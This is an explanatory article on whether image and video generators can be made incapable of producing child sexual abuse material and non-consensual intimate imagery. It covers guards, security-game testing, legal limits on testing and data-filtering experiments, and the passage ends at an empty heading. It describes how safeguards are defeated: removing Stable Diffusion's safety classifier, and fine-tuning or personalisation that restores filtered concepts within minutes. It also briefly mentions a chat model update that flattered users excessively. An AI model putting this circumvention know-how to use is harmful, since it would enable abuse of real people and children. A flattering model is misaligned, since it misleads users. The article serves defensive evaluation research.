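# Can Generative Models Be Made Incapable of Prohibited Content?

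## What is the difference between an incapable model and an unwilling one?

Image and video generators turn a written description, sometimes combined with an existing picture, into new images or footage. Their output began to pass for photography in 2022. In April of that year, OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, which was available only through the company's own service. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as files that anyone could download and run. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the new tools served art, graphics and recreation but also made it far easier to produce sexual pictures of real people.

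"Prohibited content" means anything that the law or a developer's policy forbids people to make with a model, including two kinds of illegal material. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means, in the United States, any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to wholly synthetic images too, while noting that countries differ over drawings and other fictional depictions.

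A developer can keep a generator from producing prohibited content by restraining it, for example with a filter on requests or a trained habit of declining, or by making sure it lacks the ability. The first kind of model is "unwilling", though only figuratively, since a generator has no will, and the second is "incapable". An unwilling model can still produce the content if someone removes the restraint. Someone would have to teach an incapable model the content first, which takes data, computing time and skill. A person typing requests into a website can't tell the two apart, because neither returns a picture, but the difference starts to matter once other people have the model itself.

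### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. (There are exceptions. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*, describes a November 2026 release that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence.) Stable Diffusion follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It has three parts:

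- a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers;
- an autoencoder, which squeezes a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers (the "latent") and can expand such a grid back into a picture;
- a denoising network, which does the actual drawing, inside that smaller grid.

Training works by spoiling pictures and asking the network to identify the damage. The training program takes a captioned picture, compresses it to a latent z, draws some random noise ε, and mixes the two in proportions that depend on a randomly chosen step t. An early step leaves the picture nearly intact and a late one leaves almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture zₜ, the step t and the encoded caption c, and outputs a guess ε̂ at the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that guess:

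L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this error, and repeats this over an enormous collection of captioned images. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, and subtracts part of it. It repeats the prediction and subtraction a few dozen to a thousand times. The autoencoder then expands the result into an image.

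That loss has no term for bicycles, faces or nudity. The network learns to draw bicycles because doing so lowers its error on pictures of bicycles, and the ability is spread over weights that nobody can easily identify. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that, for this reason, deleting something from a model is unlike deleting a record from a database.

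These networks can also combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. This ability, called composition, is most of what makes the programs useful, but it is a problem here because CSAM is by definition a combination of two concepts. Creţu and colleagues point out that a model may be able to combine the two even if its training set contains no CSAM.

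One more piece of machinery matters for later, because developers use it both to follow prompts and to suppress concepts. A network trained as above tends to follow its prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, fixed this by blanking out the caption at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At every step of generation the software asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

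ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t) + α · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t)]

With α = 0, the prompt has no effect. With α = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the result moves past the prompted prediction, further from the unprompted one. Suppose that for one number in the grid, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At α = 3, the software uses 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1. Values above 1 produce higher-quality pictures that match the prompt better but vary less.

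The same arithmetic with the sign reversed pushes a picture away from a concept. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) uses this idea to build a guard that needs no separate classifier, since it steers away from unwanted content using the model's own predictions about that content. This is a nearly pure case of unwillingness, because the guard relies on the model's ability to represent what it avoids.

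Editing and video models extend this design. The condition c can also be a picture, or a picture with a region masked out for the model to fill in (inpainting). Many current systems both generate and edit images, including the open-weight H3-Image, covered in TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights* (2026), and the closed model described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Editing is a significant change for NCII because the user's upload can supply the victim's likeness, so the weights need not contain it. Video models denoise a sequence of frames, and the *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same noise prediction and guidance at each step.

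### Guards outside the weights

A closed-weight model stays on its owner's computers and users send requests to it, so the owner can place checks around it that users cannot access. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such checks in detail. A language model first reads the request and refuses it if it breaks policy. A monitoring model then examines the text and any uploaded images that reach the image generator, and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to provoke violations. With one of the two models on the card, the system blocked 89.1% of attempts to get sexual content, answered 10.4% with a harmless picture, and let 0.52% through. For hateful content, it answered 87.7% with a harmless picture and blocked 11.9%.

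That 89.1% includes requests that never reached the image model, so it measures how well the guards work and doesn't show what the model could draw without them. OpenAI's *Sora 2* card describes similar guards around a video model. These check the prompt, the output frames and a transcript of the audio.

Terms of use are a legal safeguard, and the owner of a closed model can enforce them by suspending accounts. All of this depends on the owner's diligence. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used its editing feature to mass-produce NCII. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

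These guards offer little protection for an open-weight model, as Stable Diffusion showed within weeks of its release. Stability AI's announcement of August 2022, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, lists two protections. The first was a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use. The second was a safety classifier, "included by default in the overall software package", which checked each finished image and censored it if it seemed unsafe. But the classifier was a separate program and the code that called it was public, so a user could remove the check without changing the model, which had been producing the censored images all along. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason a filter protects so little once code and weights are both public. The licence was no more effective, because Stability AI could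 not see what people did on their own machines.

Stability AI's present policy reflects this distinction. According to its *Stable Safety* page, the company filters the training data of the models it develops on its own, and the effect of that filtering remains in downloaded copies. It filters prompts and outputs only in its own hosted applications and APIs.

Developers lose their filters when they release a model openly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that nobody can monitor the copies centrally or recall them. In their example, OpenAI went back to the previous version of its chat model GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with more than three million downloads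 a month.

### Restraint inside the weights, and absence

Only the safeguards that the developer has built into the weights remain when someone downloads a model. A familiar example is a chat model's trained refusal, and OpenAI (2025) reported its effect separately from that of the outside guards. On a set of hostile conversations, blocking prompts and outputs alone kept 95.5% of results within policy. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%, which removed about a third of the remaining failures, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%.

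A plain diffusion model cannot refuse in words, so suppression means that it responds to a prompt for unwanted content by producing something else, such as a clothed figure instead of a nude one. Bogen and colleagues class further training for this purpose, along with external filters, as "output suppression". They think that both have more in common with alignment, which means shaping a model's behaviour in general, than with removing anything. Such training makes the content less likely but does not guarantee that the model could never produce it. A suppressed model may therefore still be merely unwilling, although the restraint is harder to get at than a line of code.

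An incapable model, unlike an unwilling one, lacks the ability to produce the content. Creţu and colleagues mention an early model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data and then could not get it to draw a person with any prompt, harmful or innocent. That model was incapable, at least as far as prompting goes, but few people would want to use it. Narrower removals have less certain results. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still draw something very like him, using photographs of people in Halloween costumes and everything else it has learned. The absence of examples from the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, which has to be tested separately.

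### Teaching a model what it lacks

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It uses the same kind of loss as the original training, but needs far less data and time because the model can already produce good images. People have good reasons to fine-tune image models, such as matching a company's house style or improving medical illustrations. But the procedure works with any subject matter, so it can also weaken a trained restraint or teach the model a concept it lacks.

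A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made it cheap. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it for language models, and it carries over to image models. A large network consists mostly of big tables of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry in a table W₀. LoRA freezes the table and trains a correction, built as the product of two thin tables B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which has about 16.8 million entries. In that example, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries, which is 256 times fewer. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The correction is also a small separate file, so people can share it without the model, and anyone with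 a copy of the model can add it.

Personalisation is fine-tuning a model on a handful of ordinary photographs of a single subject, such as a particular dog or person, so that it can depict that subject in invented scenes. Kamachee and colleagues see this as the development that expanded the range of victims from celebrities, whom early models could already depict, to anyone with a few pictures online.

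All these methods normally require access to the weights. Some owners of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run the training themselves and can inspect what customers submit. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it without that oversight.

### Four ways to take the ability out

Developers have four techniques for removing an ability before they release a model. In data filtering, the developer removes chosen material from the training set before training begins. In concept erasure, the developer alters the trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a named concept, such as an object, an artist's style or nudity. Machine unlearning also happens after training, but it targets particular training examples and aims to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on them. Finally, before release, the developer can make a safeguard tamper-resistant,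 so that it survives later attempts to fine-tune or edit it away.

In practice, the boundaries between these stages are loose. Many researchers say "unlearning" when they mean concept erasure, and a developer may go through several stages with one model. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, for example, describes testing models for harmful abilities before release and fine-tuning them further to remove any that are found. The order matters mainly because training is expensive. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered for explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). A developer who later finds a gap in the filter must either repeat training on that scale or repair the finished weights.

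None of the four can make a model permanently incapable. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Incapability is then a matter of how many resources somebody would need to make the model produce the content. For open weights, Creţu and colleagues propose the demanding standard that successful adaptation should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. They report that the usual methods of fine-tuning and personalisation now take less than an hour on a small graphics processor.

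## How would one test that a model cannot produce something?

If incapability is a matter of effort, testing for it means measuring how much effort someone would need. Creţu and colleagues measure it with a security game, a method from cryptography. Cryptographers judge a cipher by specifying an attacker's powers and a precise condition for winning, then working out how often the attacker would win. In the version for image models, a developer has trained a model M, and an adversary wants CSAM from it.

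### The security game

The adversary makes three choices: a method T of adapting the model, a strategy P for choosing prompts, and a strategy Z for choosing the random noise from which the picture starts. One round then goes as follows:

1. The adversary adapts the model, which gives a new model M′ = T(M).
2. The adversary draws a prompt p and a noise pattern z.
3. The new model turns them into an image, x = M′(p, z).
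4. A judge labels the image. The adversary wins if the labels match the properties that the adversary wanted.

T can be fine-tuning, personalisation or no change, so prompting an unchanged model is a special case of the game. Someone using a closed-weight model can usually do only this, and has to accept the noise the service supplies. If the owner sells fine-tuning, the adversary can choose T from the options the owner offers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can freely choose T, the prompt and the noise.

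Judging the image in step 4 is difficult. In the simplest version, the judge decides only whether the image is CSAM, but an adversary may also require the image to be photorealistic or to resemble a particular child, and each added requirement makes winning harder. Creţu and colleagues used human judges and substituted a harmless concept for CSAM. At least three raters scored each image from −3 to 3 according to how confident they were that it showed the target. The researchers counted every score above zero as a win and averaged the results to get the success rate. Raters sometimes disagreed, even about whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues concluded that developers should aim to prevent images that perpetrators would find useful, because it may not be possible to determine in every case whether an image is CSAM.

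In *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the US standards agency NIST points out that consent, which defines non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), usually can't be seen in the image. A tester can check whether a model produces sexual images of an identifiable person, but has to find out from another source whether that person consented.

### Counting the tries

Let r be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

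1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues define Q as the smallest n for which this reaches 95%. Solving for n gives Q = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), rounded up. The adversary's total effort, measured in time, is then

t₁ + t₂ × Q

where t₁ is the time it takes to adapt the model and t₂ is the time it takes to generate and judge one image. The model is secure against this particular adversary if the total is at least t_max, a limit that the developer chooses.

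Suppose r is 0.23. The adversary has a 94.4% chance of having succeeded after 11 tries and a 95.7% chance after 12, so Q is 12. This is also the highest Q that Creţu and colleagues measured on any of their filtered models. At five seconds an image, 12 tries take one minute.

Now suppose the developer has done much better and r is one in a thousand. Q is then 2,995, which takes a little over four hours at five seconds an image. The developer could truthfully report that the model was safe 99.9% of the time, but the model isn't incapable in any useful sense, because a patient user would probably still get the picture within an afternoon.

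For small r, Q is roughly 3/r. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example of t_max. At five seconds per image, one machine could generate about 126 million images in that time, so r would have to be below about one in 42 million. An adversary who rented a hundred machines could generate the same number of images in about ten weeks.

The same arithmetic shows why a count of failures means little without the number of attempts. The Technology Coalition, an industry group, published *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The guide compares 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts with 500 in 10 million. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, Q is 5 in the first case and about 60,000 in the second. Generating 60,000 images at five seconds each would still take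 only about three and a half days.

Q can also overstate how much work an attack takes. The formula treats every try as independent, but a real adversary notices which prompts came close and varies them, so the success rate rises over successive tries.

### Why no test proves impossibility

Ideally, a developer would show that no adversary can win, whatever the choice of T, P and Z. Creţu and colleagues explain that nobody can prove this mathematically, because the theory of what these models can do is too immature. Experiments cannot establish it either, because even for a single T, the tester would have to try every possible prompt with every possible noise pattern.

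Sampling doesn't avoid this problem, because the formula for Q applies to the tester as well as the adversary. If a tester makes n tries and nothing forbidden appears, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that r is below about 3/n, and at that rate the adversary's Q is about n. Certifying by sampling that an adversary needs 126 million tries therefore requires making about 126 million tries and judging every image.

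Such a test would certify the model against only one way of prompting it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained small models on photographs of faces and then looked for combinations that the training pictures never contained, such as blonde hair with glasses. With 750 pictures of people in glasses in the training set, about 0.1% of the generated images showed that combination, so Q was around 3,000. They then tried to produce black hair with glasses, using a sampling method that steered the model more actively towards both attributes and a training set with only 250 pictures of people in glasses. This succeeded 27% of the time, which makes Q 10. The hair colours differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the second method succeeded far more often even though its model had seen fewer pictures of glasses. Kale and colleagues say that the first method measures propensity,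 or what a model tends to do, and the second measures capability. Showing incapability requires the second kind of measurement, and there may always be a better method that the tester hasn't thought of.

Red teams face a version of this problem when they divide their time between manual and automated testing. According to the Technology Coalition, manual testers find new attacks that automated testing misses, but their attempts are too few and too deliberately chosen to be statistically representative. Automated testing gives better statistics about known attacks. An r from automated tests is therefore likely to be too low if a person could have found a better attack.

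A Q of 12 is enough to reject a defence, but Creţu and colleagues doubt that any particular Q would justify accepting one. They expect perpetrators to share costs, rent computing power and tolerate long waits, because several days of generation may seem less risky to them than obtaining real CSAM.

### Prompts alone, or fine-tuning too

Most testing of image models consists of sending prompts and inspecting the outputs. In the game, this means fixing T at "leave the model alone" and t₁ at zero. This reasonably describes what the public can do with a closed-weight model that has no fine-tuning service. For an open-weight model, it covers only the least threatening of indefinitely many choices of T.

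Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a harmless example, Sprigatito, a cartoon cat that the Pokémon franchise introduced after the model's training had ended. They prompted the model with the cat's name and with 20 descriptions of it, five times each, and never got a picture of it. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, so Q was 2. The prompt-only test was accurate for the original model but didn't show what someone with the weights could make it produce.

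This is why Creţu and colleagues set different targets for the two kinds of release. For open weights, they want adapting the model to take about as many resources as training one from scratch, which means that t₁ alone should be about as large as t_max. No safeguard can be expected to do better, because an adversary who can train a model from scratch doesn't need the released one. Creţu and colleagues trained their own models for about five days on four graphics processors, and fine-tuned one in 16 minutes on a single processor. Ignoring differences between the processors, fine-tuning would have to take about 1,800 times as much processor time to meet the target.

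For closed weights, the target is a very large Q. For example, 0.52% of attempts at sexual content got past OpenAI's guards, which would make Q about 575 if an adversary drew on the same prompts at random. The formula doesn't account for the owner's ability to notice someone making hundreds of blocked requests and close the account, but Creţu and colleagues note that an adversary can spread the requests over several accounts.

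A test of an open-weight model therefore has to first remove every safeguard that a user could remove, then fine-tune what is left. Stability AI did much less before it released Stable Diffusion in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues found that the company ran a beta test, but they found no report of red teaming for non-consensual intimate imagery.

Fine-tuning tests also cover only some of the possible attacks. The tester must decide what data to use, how much of it, and how long to train, and a safeguard that holds under one choice may fail under another. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that even fine-tuning on unrelated data can undo a model's safety training, so testing only the obvious attack isn't enough. Such a test can show only that the testing team failed to bring the concept back using certain methods and up to a certain amount of data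 and computing time.

### When running the test is a crime

Almost nobody can lawfully run this test as described for CSAM. NIST states that it is generally illegal to produce, possess or access the material, or to attempt to. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, attempting to generate it is illegal regardless of intent or success. A tester may therefore break the law by sending prompts even if none of them produces CSAM.

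Kale and colleagues describe what United States law allows different groups to do with child sexual abuse material. Law enforcement can generate it to test a model, but may lack the money or expertise. The hotlines that process reports of abuse can hold it and train detectors on it, but cannot generate it. Developers generally can't do any of these things, apart from narrow exceptions for training detectors. Mithani reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that some states, such as Arkansas, exempted testers from state law but could not protect them from federal law. An engineer at Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety technology, told Mithani that its staff would do more testing themselves if they knew which parts were legally risky.

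According to Kale and colleagues, developers who disclose their practices say that they either test a lawful substitute, called a proxy concept, or avoid such testing altogether. Creţu and colleagues chose a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexually explicit conduct. As with CSAM, the model has to combine "child" with something else, and glasses, like nudity, can affect whether a viewer recognises the person as a child.

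A proxy of this kind works best for comparisons. If researchers train two models identically, except that they filter children out of one training set, the difference in Q between the models shows the filter's effect. If the filtered model still produces a child wearing glasses, that is strong evidence against the filter, because the model still has the concept "child" and can combine it with at least one other concept.

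It is much harder to learn from a model's failure to produce something than from its success. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their proxy, glasses. Their images all centred on faces, and any bodies in them were clothed, so the results don't apply to poses or to pictures without a face. They note that an unfiltered model might need larger training datasets to draw a more complex proxy. If a model could never draw the proxy, its failure to do so after filtering would not be evidence that filtering worked. They also can't check how well success with glasses predicts success with CSAM, because the check would be illegal.

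The Sprigatito experiment lends some support to that worry. In one variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model to associate the character with a nonsense word. The model could then consistently place the character in a forest, but it could not consistently give the character glasses until they also fine-tuned the text encoder. So a model can reliably produce one combination involving a concept but not another.

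Thorn uses a more cautious rule, which Mithani describes. If a model can draw a child and can also draw a nude adult, testers should assume that it can produce sexual images of children. Testers can apply this rule without generating anything illegal. The rule will sometimes fail a model that can't combine the two, but that seems the right way to err for open weights, since fine-tuning may teach the model to combine them.

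### Testing without making a picture

Testers can also examine a model's internal activity without producing an image. Suriyakumar and colleagues do this for LoRA add-ons. They feed random noise through the model with the add-on attached and record the activity in its middle layers. They then train a simple classifier to predict from these recordings what kind of material the add-on was trained on. Authorised organisations gave them access to add-ons specialised for CSAM, so they never handled the underlying images.

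The classifier caught every CSAM add-on for each of three base models, with a false alarm rate of about 4% at worst. But the three models had only 18, 34 and 74 such add-ons. Zero misses out of 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 15%, by the same calculation that limits what a tester can conclude from seeing no forbidden images. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading the result as near-perfect detection in practice. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) extends the idea with a method that examines the add-on's weights directly, without running the model.

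Platforms that host thousands of uploads could use such methods to screen them, but these methods test for less than the security game does. Suriyakumar and colleagues test whether somebody trained an add-on directly on a forbidden category, and they exclude abilities that arise when users combine several add-ons or merge models. A base model that nobody has specialised could pass this screening and still produce the content after 16 minutes of fine-tuning.

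## Does filtering the training data remove the capability?

The 16-minute fine-tuning figure comes from a test of data filtering, the most direct of the four techniques. For most subjects, the main difficulty in filtering is the size of the training set, but for CSAM the developer must also decide what to keep out.

### Choosing what to remove

Developers have to remove the CSAM itself, since a well-trained model can reproduce the kinds of picture it has seen. The makers of LAION-5B, the public collection of web images behind the first Stable Diffusion models, compared its images with digital fingerprints of known CSAM and searched the captions for keywords. But removing CSAM isn't enough, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography has seen both halves of the legal definition and may combine them. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a filter has to remove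 at least one half entirely. Removing either half also removes the CSAM, since CSAM contains both.

Industry guidance follows the same reasoning. In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with All Tech Is Human, Thorn advises developers to keep child-related content apart from adult sexual material in training sets for images, video and audio. Thorn (2024) announced that nine companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, had committed to the principles. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI pledges to separate the two kinds of content. Such a pledge means little for some signatories, such as Civitai, which hosts models made by others and told Thorn that it had no training data to clean.

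A developer can follow this advice by removing either sexual content or images of children. Stability AI tried the first when it trained Stable Diffusion 2 without the images that an automatic score rated most likely to be explicit, but researchers later got explicit pictures from the model. Creţu and colleagues add that "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. Childhood has a clearer boundary, the age of 18.

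A much broader filter would remove every image of a person from the training data. OpenAI filtered the data this way for a version of GLIDE in 2021, and the model did not generate a person for any prompt. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing all people is enough to stop misuse by prompting, and they wanted to know whether a narrower filter would also work.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) combines sexual content with the likeness of a particular person. Users can supply the likeness themselves, so sexual content is the only part that filtering the training data could usefully remove.

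### Finding every child in a training set

Creţu and colleagues decided to filter images of children out of the training data. They counted any depiction of a person under 18, including paintings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a body, because a model could learn a child's proportions from a sculpture and combine them with what it learned from photographs of adults.

Labelling billions of images by hand would be extremely expensive, so researchers compared more than 20 automatic detectors on images that people had already labelled. On a sample from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, the best detector that read only captions found 58.8% of the images with children, and the best that looked only at the pictures found 87.9%. The most thorough detector combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a long list of words for children, and flagged an image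 if either indicated a child. It found 93.9% of the images with children but also wrongly flagged 35.0% of those without, partly because it matched words inside other words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

Even when a filter detects 94% of the pictures of children, the model still learns from the ones it misses. The filter removed 27.2% of the 2.3 million CC3M images, but the researchers estimate that about 9,800 pictures of children remained. Their other training set, LAION-Face, had 34.3 million pictures containing human faces. The most thorough detector for that set would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to label it, so they used the CC3M detector, which found only 87.3% of the children there and left about 519,000 pictures of them. Even this faster detector took nine days on eight data-centre processors. In a collection of billions of images, a filter with the best detection rate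 they measured would miss millions of children.

### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues then trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on each collection. They gave both models in each pair the same starting weights and the same order of training pictures, so that any difference between them would come from the filter. They trained only the denoising network from scratch. Like most developers, they reused an existing text encoder and autoencoder, so those parts of the "filtered" models had been trained on data that never went through the filter.

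The target was the harmless stand-in described earlier, a child wearing glasses, and human raters judged the pictures. Filtering made the target harder to generate. On the seven-point scale, raters were about two points less confident that a picture from a filtered model showed a child with glasses. But someone using a fixed set of hand-written prompts needed only 12 tries on the CC3M model, and 9 on the LAION-Face model, for a 95% chance of at least one success. When software revised the prompts, the numbers fell to 9 and 7.

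The children generated by the filtered models also looked older. Raters put their average age at about 15, compared with about seven and a half for the unfiltered models. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, the researchers estimated a gap of 7.9 years on CC3M and 7.3 on LAION-Face. A plausible explanation is that detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, so the children left in the filtered training data were mostly teenagers. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so images of children who look that age still fall within the legal definition.

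Sixteen minutes of fine-tuning on a small sample of ordinary pictures of children, not selected for glasses, undid most of this. Afterwards, the filtered LAION-Face model needed the same number of tries as the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more. The age gap shrank to about three years. The fine-tuning only had to teach the models about children, because they had already learned about glasses in their original training and could combine the two. Similarly, someone attacking a model filtered for children would not need CSAM to fine-tune it, only ordinary pictures, which are far easier to find and lawful to possess.

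Filtering made no measurable difference to personalisation. Creţu and colleagues personalised the models on three child actors who had become famous too recently to appear in the training data. Five raters from within the project judged the results, because the researchers thought it wrong to show strangers pictures of identifiable children without their consent. The raters were about as confident with the filtered models as with the unfiltered ones that they were seeing the right child, and that the child wore glasses. The test used only ten pictures per child from each model, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected the large effect that a filter meant to protect particular children ought to have.

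### A filter that misses nothing

Creţu and colleagues designed the Sprigatito experiment to test whether these filters failed because they let thousands of children through, and whether better detectors would fix the problem. Sprigatito is a cartoon cat newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4, so for this one concept the model is equivalent to one with a perfect filter.

Fine-tuning on only 200 pictures produced the 87 successes in 100. The name might have helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for "kitten" and the model had already learned about cats. But the variant with a nonsense name did almost as well, with 85 successes, once the researchers also fine-tuned the text encoder.

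The experiment is slightly easy for the attacker, because Stable Diffusion was trained on many images of cats and cartoons, and Sprigatito combines familiar features in a new way. But a model trained without images of children would be in a similar position, since its training data would still include millions of images of adults. The result is weaker evidence about concepts that resemble nothing else in the training data.

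Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data offers limited protection for closed-weight models and none for open-weight ones. "None" is a little strong, since an attacker still has to collect some pictures and fine-tune the model. But they describe fine-tuning as a popular method among people who make CSAM, and the filter creates little extra work for anyone who was going to fine-tune the model anyway.

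### What else disappears

Filtering out images of children also removes whatever tends to appear with them. To measure this, Creţu and colleagues gave each model the prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground" 50 times. Filtering made playgrounds harder to produce for models trained on LAION-Face, where every picture contains a face and a face in a playground usually belongs to a child. It didn't for models trained on CC3M, probably because more than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds survived the filter.

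Filtering did not make women harder to generate, and in some cases it made mothers easier to generate, perhaps because a mother without children is simpler to learn. But mothers looked older after filtering, and on LAION-Face both women and mothers appeared more often as paintings or in other stylised forms. The researchers also noticed, but didn't measure, that more of the mothers wore head coverings. A standard score for overall image quality did not change significantly in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it could easily have missed these changes.

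Creţu and colleagues also tried filters that wrongly removed fewer pictures. On LAION-Face this fixed two of the problems, the older-looking mothers and the more stylised women. On CC3M it created two new ones, as the models drew playgrounds successfully less often and made mothers look more stylised. The researchers expect larger training sets to make the lost subjects easier to draw again, because more examples would survive filtering. They don't expect larger sets to fix the distortions, which arise because a filter removes some kinds of mother or playground more often than others.

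### How far the results carry over

These models were small by commercial standards, and it isn't clear how scale would change the results. Creţu and colleagues think larger models would be harder to protect, because more images of children would slip through the filter and the models would generalise better from them. They note that the LAION-Face model, which had far more training data, needed fewer tries than the CC3M model. This is weak evidence about scale, because the datasets also differ in other ways that could explain the result. Every LAION-Face picture contains a face, and the filter worked less well on that dataset. By the researchers' figures, children remained in about 2% of the filtered LAION-Face images but only about 0.6% of the filtered CC3M images.

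Glasses are a simpler addition to a picture than sexual conduct, so the stand-in leaves the gap described earlier. The researchers also didn't test a filter on the sexual half of the definition, or a child filter combined with the guards that the owner of a closed model would normally add. These omissions limit what we can conclude from the study about how hard CSAM would be to produce. They do much less to weaken the case against filtering as a defence for open weights, because the Sprigatito result came from a full-sized commercial model and didn't involve a detector.

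### Better results with text

Filtering has worked much better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that might help someone build a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, and a small classifier could check the rest. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword list had flagged.

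They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. When the models had to judge each answer separately, so that they couldn't guess by comparing the options, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on up to 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two processors. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which is enough to undo some of those safeguards, didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge of biology either.

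O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. A better attack might also have got more out of the models. Filtering also did not stop the models from using information that a user supplied. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of such text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

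Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They tried removing whole documents and removing only the tokens about medicine. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, the opposite of what Creţu and colleagues expect for images.

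As the models grew, an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training effort to teach the medicine back. A large filtered model may therefore know less, relative to an unfiltered one, and still take proportionally less effort to retrain. Retraining effort determines whether a model meets the standard that Creţu and colleagues set for open weights, under which an attack should take about as much effort as training from scratch. Rathi and Radford also found that retraining effort depended heavily on the type of filter. Their largest model took 13 times as many tokens to retrain after token filtering as a model treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

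The image filter that Creţu and colleagues used resembles document filtering because it discards a whole image, such as a playground scene, if a child appears in it. Hiding only the child might preserve more useful material and remove more of the unwanted concept, but this is a guess based on results with text.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

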